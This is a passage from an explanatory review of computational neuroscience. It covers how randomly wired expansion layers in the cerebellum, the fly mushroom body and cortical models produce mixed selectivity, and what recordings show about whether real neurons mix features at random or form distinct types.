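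This failure extends to any number of inputs. If every input changes sign, w·x changes sign too, so each step unit switches between on and off, and its two responses add up to 1. A readout's weighted sums for x and −x therefore add up to the same total for every x. This rules out XOR, just as it did for the colour and shape cells alone. A step function at zero is a constant plus an *odd* function, one that reverses sign when its input does. The product x₁x₂ keeps its sign when both inputs flip, so no weighted sum of odd functions and a constant can produce it.

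Raising the threshold solves the problem. With w = (1, 0.5) and θ = 1, the step unit fires only for (+, +), so it is a conjunction cell like the red-circle cell. If the two weights come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1, about half of all step units fire for exactly one of the four combinations, 27% never fire, and 23% copy one input.

Units of the form max(w·x, 0) also cannot produce some combinations of inputs, but only when there are three or more inputs. Each unit's response is the sum of a linear part and a part that stays the same when every input changes sign. Weighted sums of these responses cannot produce the three-way product x₁x₂x₃, which is nonlinear and changes sign when every input does. Three two-valued inputs give eight conditions, and so at most eight dimensions, counting the one for the readout's threshold. Step units with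 zero threshold can reach five of these dimensions, and rectified units with zero threshold can reach seven. Either kind can reach all eight if the thresholds vary.

Random wiring is also an inefficient way to produce complicated mixtures. Johnston and colleagues point out that random networks would need many more neurons than necessary to build codes in which each neuron combines nearly all the features, although learning rules known from the cortex could reduce the number. When each unit samples only a few inputs, a linear readout can't compute some functions at all. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that a linear readout can't determine whether an odd number of inputs is on unless at least one unit receives all of them. So if each unit samples four inputs, the readout can't do this for five inputs, however many units the layer has.

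### From the perceptron to the cerebellum

The *perceptron*, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in the 1950s, already had this design. Sensory units sent signals through random connections to a layer of threshold units, called association units, and learning adjusted the weights from those units to the output. Rosenblatt (1958) wanted a mathematics for systems whose overall organisation we know without knowing their precise wiring, and thought symbolic logic poorly suited to this. The brain's anatomy seemed to call for such a theory. In a popular account, Rosenblatt wrote that the connections from the retina to the visual projection area form a sort of map of the visual field, but appear to become increasingly random beyond that area.

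David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 applied a similar idea to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Its inputs arrive along *mossy fibres*, which contact many small *granule cells*, which in turn converge on large output neurons called *Purkinje cells*. For the cat, *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues, 2023) uses figures of about 7,000 mossy fibres feeding the roughly 200,000 granule cells that contact a single Purkinje cell. Marr and Albus proposed that the granule cells recode the input and that learning happens at the synapses onto the Purkinje cell, guided by a separate *climbing fibre*. Marr thought learning strengthens these synapses, whereas Albus thought it weakens them.

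The purpose of the recoding is *pattern separation*, or making the responses to similar inputs less similar. Suppose half the mossy fibres are active at any moment, and a granule cell samples four of them and fires only if all four are active. Two unrelated input patterns then share half of their active fibres but only one sixteenth of their active granule cells. Two patterns that share 80% of their active fibres share about 41% of their active granule cells. A Purkinje cell that learns to respond to one pattern will therefore have a weaker unintended response to the other.

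Insects have a similar circuit for smell in the *mushroom body*, where *projection neurons* carry odour signals to a much larger population of *Kenyon cells*. Other research groups arrived at the same division between fixed random units and a trained readout for practical reasons. In *reservoir computing*, which Herbert Jaeger and Wolfgang Maass developed in separate versions around 2000, the random units also excite and inhibit one another. Their activity at time t is

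h(t) = φ(W h(t−1) + U x(t)),

where W holds the random weights among the units and U the random weights from the inputs. Each unit thus mixes the current input with traces of earlier ones. For example, if a unit receives the current signal with weight 1 and, through another unit, the previous signal with weight 0.5, it repeats the arithmetic in the table, and a readout can report whether the two signals matched. Such networks may even mix too much. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, most model units were selective for every variable and combination of variables tested, whereas progressively fewer of the neurons recorded in the monkeys' anterior cingulate cortex were selective for the more complex combinations.

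Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht brought the idea into mainstream machine learning in 2007 as *random features*. They passed each input through many functions of the form cos(w·x + b), with w and b random, and trained only a linear model on the results. This approximated kernel machines, a powerful family of methods, with much less computation. Dasgupta et al. (2020), in *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations*, studied a version with sparse activity. A random matrix maps the input to a much larger layer, then the k units with the largest values are set to 1 and the rest to 0. They proved that linear functions of this layer can approximate any continuous function of the input if the layer is large enough. Sinha and Tosh, in *Optimal rates for density and mode estimation with expand-and-sparsify representations*, extended the theory to statistics by showing that a simple linear function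 of the same kind of layer can estimate a probability density.

### How many inputs each unit should sample

Although the wiring in these theories is random, the number of inputs per unit matters. *Representation learning in cerebellum-like structures* (Rudelt, Mikulasch and colleagues, 2025) gives averages of about four mossy fibres per granule cell and about seven projection-neuron terminals per Kenyon cell in the fly. Each cell could take many more, so theorists have tried to explain why the numbers are so low.

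In 2017, Ashok Litwin-Kumar and colleagues offered the best-known explanation by calculating how many inputs per cell would maximise the dimensionality of the expansion layer. A cell needs more than one input to mix anything. But two cells that sample K of N inputs at random share, on average, a fraction K/N of their inputs, and cells that share many inputs tend to respond alike. If the total number of connections is limited, a larger K also means fewer cells. Dimensionality therefore peaks at an intermediate K, and the calculated peaks for the two circuits matched the observed values of about four and about seven.

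Even a small K allows many different combinations of inputs. There are about 100 trillion ways to choose four of 7,000 mossy fibres, and only about one in 440 pairs of granule cells shares an input. A fly has about 50 types of projection neuron, which allow almost 100 million sets of seven.

Litwin-Kumar and colleagues also found that dense wiring becomes better if learning can adjust the input synapses. This fits the Purkinje cell, which has plastic synapses and a very large number of inputs. The prediction of four and seven inputs per cell therefore depends on the expansion layer itself learning little, but Rudelt and colleagues review growing evidence that it does learn.

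Other goals lead to similar numbers of connections per neuron. In *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding*, Billings, Piasini and colleagues (2014) found that networks with few connections per neuron, and a threshold that adjusts to the level of activity, could make activity sparser without losing information over the widest range of inputs. They suggest this is one reason granule cells have had about four dendrites since fish appeared. In *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation*, networks with few connections per cell learned faster than networks with many, even though both made activity sparser by a similar amount. Sparser activity alone therefore can't explain the advantage.

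*Flexible neural connectivity under constraints on total connection strength* offers a rival account that does not involve dimensionality. It assumes that a cell's total synaptic strength is limited and asks which number of inputs gives the cell the most ways to distribute that strength. If K weights can add up to at most S, the possible settings fill a volume of S^K/K!, which rises with K and then falls. For S = 7.5, the volume is largest at K = 7. A modest limit on total strength therefore favours a small number of inputs even if dimensionality is irrelevant.

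A difference between individual flies supports the dimensionality account. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* compares two wiring maps of the fly brain. In one of them, a common type of Kenyon cell is more numerous and each cell samples fewer odour channels. The researchers calculated that the number of channels that would maximise dimensionality is also lower for that brain. A match across two brains is less likely to be a coincidence than a match in one, but two brains is still a small sample, and another type of Kenyon cell adjusted partly by weakening its connections instead.

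### How many units should be active

A unit's threshold determines how often it fires. The average fraction of units active at one time is the *coding level*. A low coding level separates patterns well, but separation also magnifies noise. In the granule-cell example, if 5% of the active fibres fall silent by chance and an equal number of silent ones become active, about 19% of the active granule cells stop firing, because each needs all four of its fibres. If a cell needed only three of its four, the coding level would rise from 6% to 31%, and only about 11% of the active cells would stop firing.

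Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, analysed this problem for inputs that come in clusters, where each cluster is one stimulus and the spread within it is noise. They showed that a random expansion amplifies the noise, and more so when activity is sparser. If the input layer has few dimensions, the responses to different stimuli also overlap more than they otherwise would, which limits the benefit of adding units. Random weights are enough to add dimensions, but synapses that reflect the clusters can do better because they reduce both the noise and the excess overlap.

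The best coding level also depends on what the readout has to learn. Xie and colleagues trained readouts of random expansion layers on two kinds of task. In the first, the network had to assign random patterns to arbitrary categories and then recognise noisy versions of them. The best coding level was always below 0.1, regardless of the number of patterns, the amount of noise and the number of input variables, which agrees with the earlier finding of Barak, Rigotti and Fusi. In the second, the target varied smoothly with the input, as when the brain predicts how an arm will move. The best coding level was much higher for these tasks, especially when the target varied slowly and the readout had few examples to learn from.

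To explain the difference, Xie and colleagues split each target into components that vary slowly or quickly with the input. If c_α is the size of component α in the target, and λ_α measures how strongly the expansion layer expresses that component, the expected error on new inputs is

C₁ Σ (c_α / (C₂ + λ_α))²,

where C₁ and C₂ are the same for every component. Large values of λ_α make a component easy to learn. Dense activity gives relatively more strength to the slow components, because similar inputs activate many of the same units and the readout can carry over what it learned from one to the next. Sparse activity gives relatively more to the fast ones. Arbitrary categories depend on fast components, so the classical theories, which considered only such tasks, recommended sparse activity. A layer with the highest possible dimensionality isn't the best one for learning a smooth movement.

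They also modelled particular circuits. In a model of a two-jointed arm, the network had to predict the change in the hand's position 0.2 seconds later from the joints' angles, velocities and torques, and it did best with dense activity, meaning that a large fraction of neurons were active. For odour learning in the fly, the best fraction was below 0.1, close to the 5–10% of Kenyon cells that respond to an odour. Some experiments agree with the theory. When researchers disrupted the inhibition that keeps Kenyon cells quiet, more of the cells responded and the flies became worse at telling odours apart. Blocking the equivalent inhibition in the mouse cerebellum impaired the learning of a timed eye-blink. The theory also predicts that making activity sparser should impair smooth movement, and testing this would be more distinctive.

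The best wiring changed much less from task to task. A small number of inputs per unit was best for every smooth task Xie and colleagues tried, and networks with four excitatory inputs per unit did about as well as fully connected ones. This held only if the input neurons already responded to random mixtures of the task variables. When each input neuron encoded one variable, performance fell sharply. With three variables and four equally weighted inputs per expansion unit, only 15 combinations are possible, such as two inputs for the first variable and one for each of the others. Even a layer of 200,000 units would contain only 15 kinds of unit.

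### Selective cells in random recurrent networks

Neurons in the cerebral cortex often receive thousands of inputs, which creates a problem that granule cells avoid. If a neuron sums K random inputs, its average total input grows in proportion to K, but the variation across stimuli grows only in proportion to √K. A neuron with many inputs should therefore respond almost equally to every stimulus.

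Pehlevan and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks*, showed that a random network can solve this problem by balancing excitation and inhibition. Their model contains excitatory and inhibitory spiking neurons, randomly connected to one another and to an input layer. Each stimulus is a random pattern of firing rates in that layer. At the rates they used, the total input to a cell with 400 inputs would vary by only about 9% of the mean from one stimulus to another.

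In a balanced network, synapses are strong enough that a neuron needs only about √K of its K inputs to be active to fire, such as 20 out of 400. Alone, the excitatory inputs would drive the neuron far past its threshold, but excitation also drives the inhibitory neurons, whose output cancels most of the average input. The network settles into this balance for a range of synaptic strengths, without fine-tuning. The remaining average input is about as large as the variation in input between stimuli, so some stimuli push the neuron over its threshold and others don't.

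Pehlevan and Sompolinsky measured selectivity on a scale from 0, for a neuron that responds equally to every stimulus, to 1, for a neuron that responds to only one. Selectivity averaged 0.68 for excitatory neurons and 0.56 for inhibitory ones, compared with 0.75 for the input neurons, so the network preserved most of the selectivity of its inputs. Each neuron's preferred stimulus depended on its random connections. Although the wiring rule ignored preferences, excitatory neurons with similar preferences were slightly more likely to be connected, because a neuron tends to prefer the same stimuli as its inputs.

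A random network can also produce selectivity within a single neuron's branches. A dendrite can respond strongly when inputs from several *ensembles* (groups of neurons that are active together) land close to one another. Somashekar and Bhalla (2025), in *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks*, calculated how often this happens by chance. Suppose each ensemble has 100 neurons, each neuron connects to a given target cell with probability 0.2, and the cell has 10 millimetres of dendrite. An ensemble then makes about 20 contacts on the cell, so a given stretch of 10 micrometres has about a 2% chance of receiving one. The chance that it receives contacts from each of four ensembles is about 0.02⁴, or 1.6 in ten million. Each cell has a thousand such stretches, so about 15 cells in a population of 100,000 will have a stretch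 with contacts from all four. These cells could detect that combination without any special wiring, but their firing would indicate it only if the dendrite's response is strongly nonlinear and there is little background activity.

Random recurrent wiring can reproduce findings that seem to require a designed circuit. Experimenters trained rodents to judge whether a train of clicks or flashes was fast or slow, and found both excitatory and inhibitory neurons in the parietal cortex that favoured one choice. This suggested specialised pools of cells for each choice. Sederberg and Nemenman (2020), in *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties*, simulated the task in a network where any two neurons had a 20% chance of being connected. They scaled the inputs so that the network's average activity was the same for fast and slow trains. On average,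 about 35% of the cells still became selective, though the figure ranged from 14% to 82% between networks. A linear decoder of the whole population identified the category with 69% to 86% accuracy, compared with about 70% to 85% in the experiments. Single-cell preferences were somewhat weaker than in the recordings.

The random network developed what looked like organised inhibition, though no one had built it in. Inhibitory cells connected to excitatory cells of the opposite preference 24% of the time and to those of the same preference 18% of the time. The model predicts that a cell's preference will change when the experimenter changes the frequencies to be compared, whereas a cell in a dedicated "fast" pool should keep its preference. This is a better test than the overall match with the recordings, since different kinds of wiring can produce similar population statistics. Zhao, Pasek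 and Nemenman (2026) reached the same conclusion about dimensionality in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*. Their random network matched recordings from primate motor cortex, but networks with quite different wiring would also have matched recordings as short as the current ones.

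## Whether the mixing found in real brains is random

Random networks easily produce mixed selectivity, so the mixed cells in real brains could come from random wiring. "Random" can mean three things here. It can mean that chance determines which inputs reach a cell, regardless of what those inputs carry. It can mean that a region's cells form one continuous range of mixtures, with no distinct types. Or it can mean that the mixtures are unrelated to the task, so that a cell is no more likely to respond to a combination that matters to the animal than to one that doesn't. Each claim can be true when the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

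### Selectivity as a cloud of points

Regression makes it possible to measure how selectivities are spread. Code red as +1 and blue as −1, and circle as +1 and square as −1. Any neuron's average rates for the four objects then fit the formula

rate = m + a × colour + b × shape + c × (colour × shape),

where m is the neuron's mean rate. The numbers a, b and c are the neuron's coordinates in a *selectivity space*. The four neurons from the report's first table have these coordinates:

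| Neuron | Colour (a) | Shape (b) | Colour × shape (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure (colour) | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear mixed | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Nonlinear mixed (one pairing) | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Nonlinear mixed (the opening neuron) | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |

A population is a cloud of such points. If neurons came in distinct types, the cloud would have clumps, for example one of colour cells and another of shape cells. Researchers call a population without clumps *category-free*. If the mixtures also did not depend on the task, the cloud would be equally wide in every direction. But suppose that only XOR mattered to the animal and that every neuron had come to resemble the opening neuron, with varying strength and sign. The cloud would then be long and thin, stretched along the colour × shape axis. It would have no clumps, so a test for categories would find none, even though the cloud's direction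 would depend entirely on the task.

Random wiring produces a ball only in combination with something else, such as inputs that are already mixed. If a cell adds a colour signal to a shape signal, and more input never makes it fire less, then the size of c can't exceed the size of a or b, whatever the cell's weights and threshold. This limit is why the opening neuron needed an intermediate step. For the rectified units of the previous section, with a threshold of zero and normally distributed weights, the variance of the cloud along the colour × shape axis is about 36% of its variance along the colour axis.

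Randomly mixed selectivity also doesn't rule out learning. Wójcik and colleagues trained simulated networks of 400 units to report XOR, starting from random selectivities. When the training penalised high firing rates, the selectivities collapsed onto a single line. Without the penalty, the networks learned the task and their selectivities stayed randomly mixed. The networks received XOR as an input, so the simulation shows which selectivities survive training but not how a circuit would compute XOR.

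### Odour channels in the fly's mushroom body

The fly's mushroom body is a good place to test whether the wiring is random, because anatomists can identify the inputs. All the sensory neurons with the same odour receptor send their fibres to the same small region, or *glomerulus*, of the antennal lobe. Most projection neurons carry signals from a single glomerulus to the Kenyon cells, so anatomists can sort them into about 50 types.

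In 2013, Sophie Caron and colleagues traced the inputs of 200 individual Kenyon cells back to their glomeruli. Each cell received a different combination. The researchers found no pattern in these combinations based on the odours the inputs responded to, or on the anatomy or developmental origins of the glomeruli. Different classes of Kenyon cell did not favour particular combinations either. This is the strongest early evidence that a brain wires an expansion layer at random. It fits 2008 recordings by Mala Murthy, Ila Fiete and Gilles Laurent, in which Kenyon cells from the same small, genetically marked group responded differently to odours in different flies.

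*Drosophila olfaction* (Benton, 2022) reviews how the evidence changed. Coarse early maps suggested that the mushroom body was partly divided into zones, but single-cell tracing in part of the circuit then pointed to random sampling. A *connectome* (a map of every synapse, made with an electron microscope) later revealed some structure. Projection neurons that carry signals about food-related odours converge on the same Kenyon cells more often than expected by chance.

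A sample of 200 cells could miss this. If all 50 types are equally common and each Kenyon cell samples seven inputs at random, about 1.5% of cells should receive both of two particular types. That is about three cells in a sample of 200, and about 30 among the roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. If the true rate for the pair were 50% higher, the sample would contain one or two extra cases, well within ordinary variation. The whole population would contain about 15 extra, nearly three standard deviations above the expected number.

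The connectome study by Zhihao Zheng and colleagues (2022) also suggested how the excess arises. The axons of the food-related types tend to branch near one another, so Kenyon cells with dendrites nearby are likely to contact several of them. Each Kenyon cell may still connect at random to the axons within its reach. The wiring therefore departs from a model in which every axon is equally available to every cell, but it might fit a random model that takes position into account. In simulations, the observed wiring discriminated between odours less well than random wiring, except when the signals came through the food-related types. The fly seems to lose some general ability to separate odours and gain finer separation of those it most needs to tell apart, though this result comes from a model of the circuit.

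The larva's smaller mushroom body also combines random and ordered wiring. Katharina Eichler and colleagues mapped it completely in 2017. Most Kenyon cells mixed inputs at random, but some received input from a single projection neuron and so kept one channel unmixed. In a model, having both arrangements worked well for discrimination.

The output side is also organised. Takemura, Aso and colleagues (2017), in *A connectome of a learning and memory center in the adult Drosophila brain*, reconstructed all 983 neurons in one lobe of an adult fly's mushroom body, of which 949 were Kenyon cells. Learning occurs at the synapses from Kenyon cells to output neurons, when a dopamine signal of reward or punishment arrives while a Kenyon cell is active. Some output neurons receive input from every Kenyon cell in the lobe, so they can read out the whole expansion. Others receive different amounts of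 input from different senses, because Kenyon cells also carry visual, taste and temperature signals, and different classes of Kenyon cell connect to different output neurons. So even if a cell receives its odour inputs at random, the circuit does not mix all the signals together before the readout.

### Granule cells, from dense to sparse

Anatomy is less helpful in the cerebellum because there are so many cells and connections. *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?* (Diedrichsen and McDougle, 2026) reports that the human brain has 50 billion granule cells, more than half of all its neurons. About 40 million axons leave the neocortex on the route that supplies most of the cerebellum's input, and each Purkinje cell receives around a million synapses from granule-cell axons. The few mossy fibres that reach each granule cell often come from different sources.

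They note that this layout would give a powerful nonlinear expansion even if the connections were entirely random. Diversity also comes from the synapses onto granule cells, which differ in their dynamics, so two cells that receive the same signal can respond with different time courses. In eye-blink conditioning, where an animal learns that a tone predicts a puff of air, a Purkinje cell can use these differences to learn when the puff will come.

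In 2023, Tri Nguyen, Logan Thomas and colleagues used electron microscopy to map part of the mouse cerebellum and found that the wiring departs from the random model. Granule cells shared inputs more than chance would predict, and Purkinje cells connected selectively to granule cells. Shared inputs make granule cells more alike, which should reduce the layer's capacity. In the researchers' simulations, the loss was negligible and the redundancy made the layer's output more resistant to noise. This could explain why the wiring is not fully random, since sparse expansion strongly magnifies noise.

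For a long time nobody could check whether granule cells actually produce high-dimensional activity, because the cells are tiny and tightly packed. Early imaging results went against the theory. In 2017, Laura Knogler and colleagues found that granule-cell activity in larval zebrafish was dense, with many cells active at once. Mark Wagner and colleagues (2019), whose work is the "initial study" with negative findings that Diedrichsen and McDougle cite, imaged granule cells and cells in the motor areas of the cortex at the same time while mice learned a forelimb movement. In expert mice, the two populations shared a small set of activity patterns, and granule cells were as closely correlated with cortical cells as the cortical cells were with one another. The two populations were less similar early in training and converged as the mice improved.

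If granule cells simply copied the cortex, there would be no expansion. But the cells' inputs vary little during a single well-practised movement, which would keep dimensionality low however the cells are wired. Dense activity doesn't rule out random expansion either, since Xie and colleagues had shown that a random expansion learns smooth movements best when many of its units are active.

Frederic Lanore and colleagues (2021) recorded from hundreds of granule-cell axons at once while mice behaved spontaneously, which showed what Purkinje cells receive over a wider range of behaviour. The activity was high-dimensional, nearby axons showed little sign of similar activity, and different behavioural states occupied directions at right angles. A readout could therefore learn something about one state without much interference from the others.

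Elizabeth Fleming and colleagues (2024) tested how the granule cell layer keeps its activity patterns distinct by imaging granule cells in awake mice and selectively reducing their inhibition with a drug. Normally, inhibition kept many granule cells silent even when they received excitatory input, so each stimulus activated a small group that overlapped little with the others. Cells also combined information from more than one sense, and inhibition could change with the stimulus so that the response to two senses together differed from the response to either alone. With inhibition weakened, the mice performed worse on a learned sensorimotor task that depends on the cerebellum.

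This experiment is the most direct support for the idea that separation in the granule layer matters for behaviour. It also means feedforward wiring doesn't fully determine a granule cell's selectivity, because inhibition controls which of its inputs can make it fire. But it provides little evidence on whether the resulting selectivities are distributed as a random model would predict. Diedrichsen and McDougle call these recent results the first direct evidence of nonlinear expansion in the layer, and add that the characteristics of the code "are only now beginning to be revealed".

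### Prefrontal cells and a random network that had to learn

In the cerebral cortex, researchers can rarely trace the inputs of the cells they record, so they have instead tested whether a random network reproduces the selectivity they observe. Grace Lindsay, with Rigotti, Fusi and others, did this in 2017 using recordings from the monkeys that performed the two-object memory task described earlier. In their model, units for each task variable connected randomly to a layer of simulated prefrontal cells. They matched the model's other parameters to the data, then compared the simulated and recorded cells on the amount of mixed selectivity, the clustering of the cells' preferences and the *response density*, which measures how many conditions a cell responds to.

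The random network produced mixed cells, as expected, but the real neurons had significantly more mixed selectivity and more structure in their preferences. The model's lower level of mixing makes sense given the limit on c above, which keeps the combination effect in a cell of this kind from exceeding its single-variable effects. Noise then hides many of the small combination effects.

The researchers next added *Hebbian learning*, a rule that strengthens the connections from inputs that are active when the receiving cell is active. Suppose a cell receives 6 units of current for red, 4 for blue, 6 for circles and 4 for squares. Its total current is 12 for the red circle, 10 for the red square and the blue circle, and 8 for the blue square. With a threshold of 11, it fires weakly, at 1, for the red circle alone. If learning strengthens the red and circle inputs to 8 each and weakens the other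 two to 2, keeping the total strength the same, the currents become 16, 10, 10 and 4. The cell now fires at 5 for the red circle and still not for the others. The combination effect c has grown from 0.25 to 1.25, which makes it much harder for noise to hide.

With this kind of learning, the model matched the prefrontal data on mixed selectivity, clustering, response density, noise and the overall distribution of selectivities. Lindsay and colleagues tried two versions of the rule, and the simpler one, which is also easier to imagine in a real synapse, fitted better. The results suggest that chance gives each cell an initial bias and experience exaggerates it. This does not show that the monkeys' neurons developed this way, because the recordings came from trained animals and the researchers could only infer the earlier state. The model also predicts that training increases mixed selectivity,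 and others could test this.

### Prefrontal selectivity from the first day of training

Wójcik and colleagues recorded the earlier state in two macaques that had never seen the task or its stimuli, beginning with the first session. In the task described earlier, where the XOR of a colour and a shape predicted reward, the animals only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. The monkeys increasingly looked away when no reward was coming, which ended the trial and showed that they were learning. The researchers moved the electrodes before every session to reach new cells, and excluded no neuron because of its selectivity. They divided the sessions into four stages and compared the cloud of selectivities at each stage with the ball and the needle.

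In the first two stages the cloud was statistically indistinguishable from the ball. By the third stage it had begun to differ from the ball, and by the fourth it had moved well towards the needle. Decoders became worse at identifying colour and shape separately but remained as good as before at XOR. They also became worse at identifying the shape's width, which never affected the reward. Shattering dimensionality, averaged over the 35 even splits of the eight conditions (two colours, two shapes and two widths), also fell. The share of variance along the largest principal component rose from 47% to 58%, another sign that fewer dimensions dominated.

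The early stage is harder to interpret than the later change. Failing to distinguish a cloud of coefficients from a ball doesn't prove that the cloud is a ball. Estimation errors also make any cloud rounder, because in a balanced design they are about equally large in every direction, so weak early selectivity could look more random than it is. These errors can't explain the later shift, because each stage contained the same number of trials.

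Another difficulty is that after learning, a cell that fires for the rewarded pairings may be signalling the expected reward or helping to prepare a response. To avoid this, the researchers introduced two new colours, pink and khaki, which determined the meaning of the shapes just as blue and green had. They then looked at activity after the colour appeared but before the shape did, when the animal couldn't yet know whether a reward was coming. At that point the *context*, meaning which of the two shape rules applies, is useful to the animal, but whether the colour is from the old or the new set is irrelevant.

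This time the cloud was not round at first. The cells mainly distinguished new colours from old ones, which the researchers attribute to novelty. In the second stage the cloud became indistinguishable from the ball, and in the third and fourth it stretched along the context axis. So a random-looking distribution can follow a structured one, and isn't simply the starting state of cortex.

By the end, individual cells also treated the two sets more alike. The correlation between a cell's context preference in the old colours and its context preference in the new ones rose from −0.15 (not significant) to 0.37. For shape, the corresponding correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.48. A decoder could identify the context about equally well early and late, so the change was in how the information was arranged.

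The researchers also reanalysed older recordings from four monkeys that had learned to report whether two successive shapes matched. Matching is another form of XOR, and both answers could earn a reward, so the signal for a match could not be a signal for reward. Selectivity again moved towards the variable the task required. Both this experiment and the main one sampled populations before and after learning without following the same cells, so they can't show whether individual neurons changed their preferences or different neurons became active.

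These results can be reconciled with the model of Lindsay and colleagues, which gains mixed selectivity with learning. A cell that responds only to the XOR of colour and shape has nonlinear mixed selectivity for the two features, so learning can strengthen nonlinear mixing while making the population less random. In the XOR experiment, learning reduced the variety of mixtures by removing selectivity that the task did not use.

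Wójcik and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with that of Rigotti and colleagues, who found nearly maximal dimensionality in trained monkeys. Wójcik and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks and the training. Their monkeys saw one complete task that never changed for about five weeks, whereas researchers often teach monkeys a complex task in parts, or switch between blocks in which different information matters. An animal that will soon need the information it is currently ignoring has reason to keep representing it. If they are right, trained cortex should keep many dimensions when the animal faces many demands and lose them when it faces only one. They speculate that a new task first relies on the flexible dynamics of a reservoir and that slower synaptic changes follow, but they did not measure any synapses.

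They also warn against equating randomness with dimensionality. Pure cells for several variables can have more dimensions than a random mixture of fewer variables. For example, separate cells for colour, shape and width span three dimensions, while cells that mix only colour and its interaction with shape span two, however random the mixtures.

### Categories across the mouse cortex

The most openly disputed claim is that there are no distinct types of cell. Researchers usually test it by describing each neuron by the direction of its point in selectivity space, so that colour cells with weak and strong responses count as alike. They then find the angle between each neuron and its nearest neighbours and compare the average with that expected for a smooth cloud of points. If 100 neurons have directions scattered at random around a circle, the average angle to the nearest neighbour is 1.8 degrees.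 If the same neurons fell into two types of 50, each scattered at random over 20 degrees, the average would be about 0.2 degrees.

In 2014, David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland tested whether neurons in the posterior parietal cortex form groups with similar responses. They recorded from rats judging the rate of sounds and flashes, and found a "category-free" population, meaning one without distinct groups. Testing for groups has an advantage over labelling cells pure or mixed, because the label depends on which variables the researcher chooses.

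Results were hard to compare, however, because laboratories used different species, regions and tasks. Lorenzo Posani, Stefano Fusi and colleagues addressed this in a study published in *Nature* in July 2026, an early version of which supplied the result on shattering dimensionality mentioned above. CNRS's *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy* (2026) summarises the study. The researchers examined how more than 14,000 units from 43 regions of the mouse cortex encoded sensory, cognitive and movement variables. The recordings came from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose laboratories all use the same task. The mice earned a reward by turning a wheel to bring an image to the centre of a screen.

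Within a single region, distinct types were rare and limited to the primary sensory areas. Elsewhere the responses formed "an undefined blob", according to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, which reported on the preprint. But across the whole cortex, responses did form clusters, which followed the anatomical connections between regions. According to the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, the researchers could tell with surprising accuracy which part of the cortex a neuron came from by its responses. Posani compares this to a map of voters, where whole districts lean one way although every street contains a mixture of opinions.

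The findings support the claim about distinct types within most regions, but not the idea that the cortex as a whole mixes its variables at random. A region's place in the network of connections influences which variables its cells favour. The study also found that neurons rarely duplicate one another, which matters for a linear readout because copies add no dimensions.

Posani and colleagues conclude that every region reaches maximal separability given the information it encodes. Suppose a task has three two-valued variables, and so eight conditions, but a region does not encode one of the variables. No readout could separate conditions that differ only in that variable. This leaves four distinguishable conditions, and the region's separability is maximal if a linear readout can divide those four in every possible way. A region can therefore have maximal separability and still be useless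 for many tasks.

Churchland, who helped produce the recordings but took no part in the analysis, sees an evolutionary advantage in this arrangement. She told The Transmitter that a brain is easier to organise if its axons don't need precise targets. That would explain why a brain might tolerate random mixing, but learning would also produce a diverse population if it shaped each cell differently.

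### The case for specialised cells

Some studies support the view that neurons fall into categories. Junya Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, a region behind the eyes involved in choices about reward. The rats had to combine uncertain perceptual evidence with the size of a reward. The cells fell into distinct groups in a clustering analysis that assumed nothing about what they encoded. The researchers then compared these groups with a model of how the rats chose and found that each group's responses matched one quantity in the model, such as the rat's confidence in its decision.

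Their most interesting evidence was that orbitofrontal neurons projecting to the striatum, a deep brain structure important in learning from reward, carried a sustained signal for one variable, the overall value. If the wiring sorts cells in this way, a test on the whole region might find no distinct clusters of cells even though each target receives a fairly specialised signal rather than the full mixture.

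In 2021, David Hocker and colleagues found five groups of cells in the same region in rats that chose between uncertain rewards. The groups were not pure categories, since all five encoded the rat's choice and the reward it received. One group stood out by encoding the history of earlier rewards shortly before a choice. Mixed cells can therefore form clusters, and a population without clusters can still be organized around the task.

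Results for the orbitofrontal cortex remain split. *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* cites studies in rats and monkeys in which single neurons encode one quantity, such as the value of a particular offer or of the chosen option, and others that found cells with mixed selectivity and little clustering. Benjamin Hayden's group found that the brain relied on a diverse population of neurons rather than a special cluster of value cells when choosing between risky options.

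Another argument for specialised cells is that a network may depend on them more than on other cells. In *Linear and categorical coding units in the mouse gustatory cortex*, mice tasted mixtures and reported which taste dominated. Population activity at first varied gradually with the proportions of the mixture, then switched to an all-or-none signal for the choice just before the decision. Some neurons followed one of these patterns, and many followed neither. The researchers built a recurrent network model of the region and silenced its units. Silencing the graded or the all-or-none units disrupted both the activity and the model's choices, whereas silencing many of the other units had no effect.

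This result counts against the view that hard-to-label cells contribute most to performance, at least on that task. But it comes from a model, and testing one task will make cells look dispensable if they are useful mainly for other tasks. For example, silencing the red-circle cell would not hurt a readout of colour, but it would make a readout of XOR fail. To show that the other cells are useless, one would have to silence them and then test whether the animal can learn a new task.

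Specialised groups of neurons can also span the borders between regions. *Neural activity profiles reveal overlapping, intermingled subpopulations spanning area borders* describes five areas of mouse cortex involved in touch and movement. The researchers summarised each neuron by five features of its response over time, then used an algorithm that places similar neurons close together on a flat map. Neurons from every area were scattered over most of the map, but the densest concentrations were in different places for different areas. This agrees with Posani and colleagues on the variety within each area, but suggests that a smaller number of intermingled groups underlie it. The algorithm tends to exaggerate clumps, so the map alone can't show whether the groups are distinct.

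### What the choice of cells and tasks can hide

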